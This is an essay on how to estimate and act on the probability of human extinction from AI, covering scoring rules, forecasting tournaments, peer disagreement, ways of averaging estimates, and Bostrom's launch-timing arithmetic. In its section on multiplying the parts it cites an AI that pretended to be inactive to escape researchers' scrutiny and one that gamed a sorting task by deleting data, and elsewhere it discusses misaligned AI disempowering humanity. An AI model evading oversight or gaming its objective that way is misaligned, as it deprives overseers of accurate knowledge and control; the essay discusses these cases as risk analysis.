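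A forecaster who can't explain a number may still ask for trust because of a good record. Researchers grade records with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score if they report the probability they actually believe.

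Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large set of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is therefore the better forecaster, and G's error could matter a great deal for extinction, because G would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%.

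Their scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1% would be as follows.

| | F forecasts 0.1% | G forecasts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score, event does not happen | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic score, event happens | −6.91 | −4.61 |
| Brier score, event does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score, event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |

G nearly always scores slightly worse, and once in a thousand times scores better. The usual difference is tiny compared with how much ordinary events change both forecasters' scores, such as the 0.84 points between −0.36 and −1.20.

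The number of forecasts needed to notice the difference depends on G's lower limit, ε, which is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below this limit. On those events, F's average advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, which squares an already small error. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² (0.0001 points) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (0.000001 points) under the Brier score.

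Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this. Their variance is roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores varies by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage shows up only once N is large enough to make this smaller than the advantage itself. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows with 1 divided by the square of the advantage:

- Logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸, or a hundred million forecasts.
- Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 10¹², or a trillion forecasts.

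These figures are orders of magnitude. With the constant factors included, a 95% chance that F outscores G would take about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score, more than anyone will ever make. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates very small risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

But the enormous numbers are needed only if F and G forecast different events, because one of them may then get an easier set. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Roughly five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts would imply ten. Given enough time, an organiser could therefore detect a habit of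 exaggerating small risks. It would be much harder to show that someone who judges freak weather and sporting upsets well also judges AI well, so the case against track records rests mainly on the lack of a reference class.

The tournament's organisers relied instead on reciprocal scoring, in which people predict one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has worked elsewhere, for instance in forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But the method requires that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first condition holds when there is so little evidence to study. The second may also fail now that the 2022 medians are public, because later participants can start from them. Estimates might then converge without anyone learning anything new about AI.

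### Are the estimates too high or too low?

If governments knew whether the estimates were too high or too low, they could correct for it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, largely because of who makes them. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and colleagues then reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

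Narayanan and Kapoor also blame forecasters' incentives. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number from the upper part of the range they consider plausible. The best choice is the mean of that range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. They suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a true belief. Yet for a single event, the mean is this forecaster's probability that it will happen. Reporting 3.4% is therefore not a bias, though it may mislead readers who don't know how uncertain the forecaster is.

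titotal describes another way to err on the high side. Someone who knows little about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to rule out an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. The mistake is to treat ignorance of a subject as a reason to think that an event is fairly likely.

titotal also lists biases that would make estimates too low. Normalcy bias leads people to expect the future to resemble the present, and the ostrich effect leads them to avoid information that might frighten them. Experts can underestimate dangers too. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. One miscalculation about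 a bomb is weak evidence about AI. The tournament supplies something closer to the subject, since both superforecasters and AI experts expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

Narayanan and Kapoor know of reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low. They find these less persuasive than the reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high, and leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But where the burden of proof lies doesn't show which way the estimates err. Nobody has measured the size of any of these biases in forecasts of extinction, so a government has no sound basis for adjusting the figures up or down.

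### Acting without a reliable number

A government may be able to act without settling on an estimate. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson replies that regulators have long dealt with risks they could only estimate or guess at, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but thinks policymakers should not wait for precise figures when most experts warn of a catastrophe.

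The reply is effective against the view that all regulation should wait until the risk is quantified, but it gives less support to a ban. Tokson was supporting California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to take basic safety measures, and evidence that justifies a safety requirement may not justify prohibition. He also wrote that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that was true only for some wordings of the question.

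Defenders of forecasting also reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about probability, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Numbers also let other people check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose a person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, but says such an attack would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These views are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated estimate. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had said only "extremely unlikely".

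A series of forecasts can also show how opinion shifts as evidence arrives. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. News outlets were meanwhile publishing confident and contradictory predictions. This is only one success, on a question answered within weeks, so it supports relying on short-term forecasts of AI capabilities much more than on forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree, because they favour using forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects in policy if the questions are unambiguous.

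Numbers can also mislead policymakers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Another objection comes from Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. A government can decline to state a probability, but it can't avoid choosing, and each choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. Suppose a minister compares expected values and believes that extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits a ban would forgo. Opposing the ban then makes sense only if it would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 percentage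 points, and supporting it makes sense only if the reduction would be larger. This argument doesn't establish the true probability, and it doesn't apply to people who decide by some other rule, but it shows that ignoring the estimates is not a neutral position.

This objection also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They could reply that comparing two policies may be easier than measuring the total risk. A doctor, for example, may know that smoking raises a patient's risk of a disease without knowing by how much. They would still need evidence for the comparison, as supporters of a ban do.

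Another commenter pointed out that a single p(doom) figure is the wrong kind of number for choosing a policy. If astronomers expected governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would give a low probability of an impact, but governments would be wrong to conclude that they needn't act. Judging a ban requires one estimate of the risk with the ban and another without it. Most published figures mix the two, since forecasters build in guesses about what governments will do. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because the risk had started to get politicians' attention. That reason would no longer hold if governments saw the lower estimates and relaxed.

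### Multiplying the parts

Tokson also rejects the claim that extinction from AI has no useful precedents. He divides the scenario into the development of an AI more capable than humans, the failure to align it, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one. His precedents for the first are games such as chess and Go, where machines already surpass people. For the second, he cites an AI that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and another that pretended to be inactive to escape its researchers' scrutiny. For the third, he notes that species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. He proposes that forecasters estimate a probability for each part and multiply them.

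As with the five-step argument for extinction, moderate differences between forecasters multiply, and they multiply more when the story is divided into more parts. If one forecaster gives each of the three parts 40% and another gives each 60%, their totals are 6.4% and 21.6%, a factor of more than three. If they gave the same probabilities to each of six parts, the totals would be 0.4% and 4.7%, a factor of more than eleven.

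The parts of an estimate also depend on each other. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win, at 2%. Silver had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the connections between the stages, because a candidate who has survived several of them is probably stronger than he looked at the start. An 80% chance at each stage would have given Trump a 26% chance overall. The same problem arises with AI, because a world in which developers have failed to align a superintelligence may also be one in which their other precautions are poor. Forecasters have no records from such a world to help them estimate the later parts.

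Dividing the scenario into parts also doesn't solve the reference class problem. Tokson's extinction rate is a comparison of the present with the past, not the probability that any particular species will die out. Most species have survived alongside humans so far, while large mammals disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. A forecaster who compares humanity with species in general will get a much lower probability of extinction than one who compares it with mammoths, and Tokson gives no rule for choosing between the two comparisons. Forecasters can use his method to find which part they disagree about, but the total will be no more reliable than the estimates that go into it.

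### A probability and the confidence it deserves

Suppose an engineer who has tested thousands of valves tells a minister that one type has a 5% chance of failing within ten years. An adviser gives the same figure for a coup in a country that few people have studied. The engineer's estimate deserves more confidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser say that confidence in an estimate depends on three things: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction do badly on the first two, because the evidence is poor and reasonable people's estimates vary widely.

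Low confidence in an estimate does not make the risk smaller. If the minister had to decide at once and cared only about expected value, the two 5% figures would count equally. Confidence matters when the minister can wait, because further research might change the adviser's figure much more than the one based on test results. It also matters when the minister has to justify the decision to people who would have guessed 0.1%. The test results might persuade them, but the adviser's word probably would not. So an official who reports a p(doom) of 5% to a cabinet should state the confidence separately rather than lower the number to express doubt.

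### Have Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds?

They repeated the argument in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The example partly works against them, because the 2% estimate was useful before those measurements were made. But that estimate was based on measured orbits, and forecasts about AI lack that kind of support.

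In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer robust policies instead, meaning ones that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Such policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on who can build powerful AI, because these would concentrate power and be very hard to enforce.

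Narayanan and Kapoor have since specified what would count against their wider view that AI is a "normal technology". In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed on a test with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. If AI that can do virtually everything people can do is developed and deployed within a decade, the "normal technology" view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that their whole thesis "might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

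Some evidence of movement in that direction appeared a year later. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report. Faster research with AI's help also differs from AI that improves itself without people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already argued that even self-improving AI would face limits outside the system, such as the time organisations take to adopt it. In June 2026 their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

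The argument about probabilities would still apply if their forecast of gradual change proved wrong. The risk might well be higher than they think, but forecasters would still have no reference class for extinction from AI.

### Precise figures, ranges and thresholds

Precise estimates of the risk are not reliable enough to guide policy. Nobody has shown that 3% is a better estimate than 1% or 10%, so a law that is justified only if the risk is above 2% would rest on a guess. A median of many forecasts is no better founded, since the forecasters may share the same errors.

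A range is easier to defend than a single estimate, though its ends are also matters of judgment. A range of informed estimates from 0.1% to 50% describes a disagreement, and the true probability may lie outside it. The range is still useful if the same choice would be best at every probability within it. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a probability of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another researcher, gave about 20%. They agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case, so they did not need to settle on a number.

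The same test can give different answers for different policies. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%, and a ban only if it is above 1%. Both thresholds are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, because a ban would require giving up far more. Nearly every estimate in the range would support the reporting rule, but the ban's threshold falls in the middle of the range, where the unreliability of the estimates matters most. A supporter of the ban could try to show that its real threshold is much lower, either because extinction would be so bad or because the ban would sacrifice less than its critics think. An opponent could argue that the threshold is higher than any reasonable estimate of the risk. Both could make their case without a reliable p(doom), but they would have to defend some claim about which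 probabilities are reasonable.

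## What should a reasonable person believe when well-informed people disagree this much?

Someone who has studied the arguments about AI and settled on a 1% risk of extinction will eventually meet someone equally well informed who says 30%. Philosophers call this peer disagreement. They ask whether the disagreement itself is evidence, beyond the other person's arguments, and how much it should change one's mind.

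### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is confident that everyone owes $43, the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight. Christensen thinks both should now treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. This is the conciliatory view, which holds that people should move towards a peer's opinion when they learn that the peer disagrees.

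Christensen uses a medical example to argue against calling both opinions reasonable and leaving them unchanged, though doing so may seem more tolerant. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One gives theory A a probability of 65% because it is simpler, and the other gives it 35% because theory B fits the data better. The treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports the colleague's figure just as well, it seems wrong to go ahead with the treatment on the strength of the 65%. The first doctor should either find fault with the colleague's reasoning or move toward the colleague's estimate.

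*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as one's own. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude that she had been right in about seventy of them and was much the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that she could learn this only by comparing her friend's answers with her own.

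Kelly rejects the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On his "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. Someone who has read strong evidence correctly may therefore move less than halfway towards a peer who has misread it. Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of belief. If one person is 70% confident and another slightly less so, and each regards the other's figure as reasonable, neither seems to have a reason to change. But this covers only small differences. It would be strange if the same evidence made both 0.12% and 20% reasonable, since the second figure is more than 160 times the first.

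Weatherson notes that able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard its defenders should not be very sure of it. Most people don't need to settle this dispute before thinking about AI. On Kelly's view, people who have assessed the evidence well can favour their own reading, but a minister or voter who has not assessed it has no reading to favour. They are choosing between advisers who disagree, and have reason to give some weight to both.

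### Are the two camps peers?

Kelly (2006) counts people as peers if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in qualities such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came fairly close to meeting this standard after eight weeks of exchanging arguments. Under Elga's more demanding definition, a person counts someone as a peer on a claim only if they think the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it.

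Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is clever and well informed, but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get that question wrong too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. If Ann also set aside her views on all the related questions, Elga thinks she would have no definite opinion about Beth's ethical judgment.

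In the dispute about AI, each camp's estimate depends on how quickly it thinks the world can change and how far it trusts an argument with several theoretical steps. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the disagreement to differences in how much it takes to convince people and how comfortable they are with simple models. He compares it to the early twentieth century, when the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about climate change because they believed different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. An outsider in 1910 could not have settled the question by judging which man was the better scientist, and had no good reason to be sure of either conclusion.

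But the camps have more in common than Ann and Beth. Both expect AI to overtake people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100, and superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the tournament's short-term questions. Elga thinks people who share much of their outlook should give each other's opinions significant weight. By that standard, the concerned participants moved only a little, from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics moved far too little, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

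Counting supporters won't settle the disagreement either, because people who repeat someone else's argument add little evidence for it. Elga accepts that a person who disagrees with 99 peers should give the peers' opinions far more weight than their own, but only if the peers reached their conclusions independently. Superforecasters often discuss forecasts together, and many people who worry about AI belong to one community and have read the same essays.

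### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

Suppose an outsider decides to give the two camps equal weight. Kelly illustrates the equal weight view with an agnostic who gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5 and an atheist who gives it 0.1. Splitting the difference takes both to 0.3. This is the arithmetic mean. For the median estimates of existential catastrophe from the adversarial collaboration, it gives

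(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%.

Another method averages odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it won't happen, or p / (1 − p). The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which can then be turned back into a probability:

- The odds for 20% are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.
- The odds for 0.12% are 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012.
- Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173.
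- As a probability, this is 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%.

"Split the difference" can mean either method, and the choice matters more in some cases than in others. It hardly matters for Kelly's agnostic and atheist, where the second method gives 25% instead of 30%, but for AI the two answers differ by a factor of six.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two figures is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. For example, if a fair coin toss decides whether a ball is drawn from an urn in which 20% of the balls are black or one in which 0.12% are, the chance of drawing a black ball is 10.06%. Anyone who offered bets on black at odds based on 1.7% would lose money in the long run.

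One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that the arithmetic mean barely depends on how low a low estimate is. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%, though their estimate would have been over a thousand times lower. The geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.05%. This sensitivity can also be a fault, because a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however many other people disagree.

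The geometric method also gives the same result whether the estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose both camps learn of something four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply its odds by four, which also multiplies the geometric mean of their odds by four and brings the combined probability to about 6.5%. With arithmetic means, the order matters. Updating both estimates and then averaging gives about 25%, while averaging first gives about 31%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence also bears on whom to trust. It was more likely on the concerned camp's view, so that camp should now get more than half the weight, and with this correction both orders give 31%.

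Whether to use the geometric or the arithmetic mean depends on what the two figures represent. If people with the same general approach have read the same evidence imperfectly, as two weather forecasters might, the geometric mean is a sensible default. If the figures come from rival views of the world, one of which is roughly right, the arithmetic mean is more suitable. The debate about AI looks more like the second case. But it is hard to justify giving the two views equal weight, and the result depends heavily on the weights. An outsider who thinks the concerned camp has a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%.

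### Low risk in most simulated worlds

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a prize contest, shows how much the choice of average can matter. The essay divides the route to catastrophe into six steps, such as alignment proving difficult and a misaligned AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity. Forty-two people interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The averages ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

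The author thought this calculation hid the respondents' uncertainty, and therefore ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. A single very low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it because even multiplying by 100% changes nothing. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original figure.

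Critics of the essay accepted that most of the simulated risks were low, but objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. Suppose, for example, that catastrophe requires two steps, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are below 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 12.5%. But the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 25%, which is higher because of the 81% case. Similarly, about 5% of the essay's simulations gave a risk of at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is already more than the headline figure.

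The author had warned readers not to overemphasize the 1.6% figure and cared more about the spread of the results. That part of the argument still holds. People who are probably in a low-risk world, but may be in a very dangerous one, should try to find out which it is, and they can't learn that from an average. The simulations also assume that every step is necessary for catastrophe and that a respondent's answers to the different steps are independent. The author acknowledges that the conclusion depends on the model's structure.

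### A calculation is only as safe as its argument

Some people arrive at a tiny risk by multiplying many small probabilities, and others arrive at near certainty by a chain of reasoning that seems to have no gaps. In both cases the reasoning might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in connection with fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. When a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe X, they point out, the figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

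P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. The reader should conclude that the risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

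Mistakes in arguments are common enough to matter. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues estimate that hospital staff get 1–2% of doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. Arguments about superintelligence use less mature theories than spaceflight or medicine, so it would be very optimistic to put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand.

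The skeptic with the lowest estimate in the adversarial collaboration ended by putting the risk at one in a million. Suppose this person allowed a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate was flawed, and thought the risk would be 2% if it was. The total risk would be about 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. To stay at one in a million, the skeptic would have to be almost certain that the reasoning was sound, or think the risk would be negligible even if it was flawed.

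Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but they think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 30%. Their overall estimate should fall to about 93%, which is still very high but raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 7%.

Some pessimists would not accept the 30%. They think that building something more intelligent than its makers is dangerous by default, so not understanding it would make matters worse. If they put the risk at 95% even when their main argument fails, their total falls only to 99.4%. This reply is consistent, but it depends on the claim that such a system is dangerous by default, which could also be wrong. A second argument helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and many arguments for doom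 make similar assumptions about how AI will pursue goals.

Allowing for errors in the argument changes mid-range estimates far less than extreme ones. Ord and colleagues think it might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%, assuming the argument is very reliable. An outsider who is deeply unsure of a 10% estimate could still change it a lot, but wouldn't know whether to raise or lower it without some idea of what the risk would be if the reasoning failed.

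### Agnosticism about existential risk

People who don't know which argument to trust can spread their belief over several, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell recommends in *X-Risk Agnosticism*. Humanity has never wiped itself out, which suggests that the risk of it doing so is low. The apparent absence of alien civilisations suggests a high risk, because it may mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. One could also defer to specialists or assess the arguments directly. Chappell is unsure which approach is best, so he gives some credence to each.

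This kind of agnosticism is less neutral than it sounds, because an agnostic can't dismiss the gloomier approaches and so must give them some weight. Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the risk of existential catastrophe this century, and leans towards 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and Chappell admits that they are basically made up. The argument for giving the gloomier approaches some weight is more convincing than the numbers. One good objection might lower an agnostic's estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but it is hard to imagine an objection that would defeat every approach at once.

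A weakness of the method is that nothing determines which approaches belong on the list or how much each should count. If each approach gets an equal share, dividing the optimistic ones more finely lowers the total, and dividing the pessimistic ones more finely raises it. Chappell also allows that people who know the subject better may reasonably hold more extreme views in either direction. Agnosticism is therefore advice for people who haven't studied the question closely, and it gives them no reason to call a specialist irrational for saying 20%.

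### A range instead of a number

Chappell's agnostic still arrives at a single probability. Other philosophers think that scanty evidence doesn't support any exact degree of belief, and that the right response is an imprecise credence, which covers a range. As Christensen explains, they represent a person's state of mind by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Someone whose credence in catastrophe is 0.1% to 20% isn't prepared to say that 5% is a better estimate than 2%. A range describes many people's opinion of AI more accurately than "1%" does, because they have no basis for weighting the figures within it to produce an average.

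Elga has objected in later work that imprecise credences give bad guidance. Suppose a person has so little evidence about a claim H that their credence in it runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers them two bets, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. A person with a precise credence who cares only about expected winnings will accept at least one, because the first is favourable at any probability of H below 60% and the second at any probability above 40%. For the person with the imprecise credence, each bet is favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others, so it seems permissible to refuse the first and then the second, giving up a certain $5.

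One reply is that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair. The pair wins $5 at every probability in the range, so a person with an imprecise credence should take both. If the second bet comes as a surprise after the person has refused the first, the certain gain is no longer available, and refusing the second is no less reasonable than it would be for someone who had never heard of the first. The reply works, but someone with an imprecise credence has to plan ahead, while someone with a precise one can take each choice as it comes. That is a disadvantage for a government that makes many related decisions over several years. It shows that an imprecise credence needs a careful decision rule, but not that the evidence supports a precise one.

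The lack of a precise probability also doesn't justify having no opinion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA about the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. They knew more about their rocket than anyone knows about superintelligence, but Price regards this as a difference of degree.

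### The same belief, different numbers

Some of the disagreement about AI comes from different conventions for talking about unprecedented events. Some people report the probability their own best model gives, so if they see almost no way for humanity to survive superintelligence, they say 90% or more. Others think nobody can foresee such events well enough to justify a figure like that, because even the concepts in the model may turn out to be the wrong ones. For example, people may argue for years about how fast an AI could improve itself and then find that the question hardly mattered. Skeptics of such figures take "90%" as a claim to extraordinary foresight, and the conversation turns from AI to whether anyone could know such a thing.

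The first speaker could avoid this by saying "I have looked for ways in which we survive and found very few that are plausible". One listener may think this justifies a credence of 90% and another only 10%, but both can now ask which ways the speaker considered and rejected, and why. The new wording won't remove all the disagreement, since people differ about how much to allow for what they haven't thought of. It also affects the averages, because if one camp's figures describe its models and the other's already include a large allowance for error, an average mixes different quantities.

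### Which beliefs can an outsider defend?

An outsider can test a belief by working out how much trust in each camp it implies. The table shows the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 for different weights on the concerned camp's estimate of 20%, with the remaining weight on the skeptics' 0.12%.

| Chance that the concerned camp is right | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
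| 50% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 18.0% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% is giving the concerned camp only about a 4% chance of being right. The table leaves out people who think catastrophe is nearly certain, and each percentage point of trust in their view raises the estimate by at most one point. Someone who gives their view a 15% chance of being right, the concerned camp 75% and the skeptics 10% will arrive at about 30%. A range of roughly 1% to 30% therefore seems defensible for a person who has listened to all sides and has no strong argument of their own.

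Confident optimism is hard to defend. An outsider who puts the risk below 0.1% must give the concerned camp's estimate of 20% less than a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Very few people have good grounds for that much confidence about the future of AI. A specialist might have a powerful argument for a lower figure, but it would have to be more reliable than arguments in this field usually are.

Confident pessimists face a similar test. Someone who puts the risk above 95% must give less than a 6% chance to the view that it is 10% or lower, even if every other view implies certain doom. Many well-informed people put the risk at 10% or lower, including experts who expect rapid progress. To put it between 30% and 95%, a person needs a definite reason to think that things go badly by default, and must trust that reason over the judgment of capable people who have heard it and disagree. Someone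 who has studied the question for years may have such a reason, but can't expect others to adopt the same number just because those others have failed to refute the reasoning.

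## What does weighing expected costs and benefits recommend?

To judge a ban by its expected value, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe between 1% and 30% also needs to estimate how much superintelligence could benefit or harm people. The result depends on the risk, but at least as much on whether superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives and whether future generations count.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger widely known, examines the harm that delay could do in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The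 operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die before long anyway.

Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people who would exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he examines its implications because he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

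### Launching now or never

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy if

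(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold falls if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

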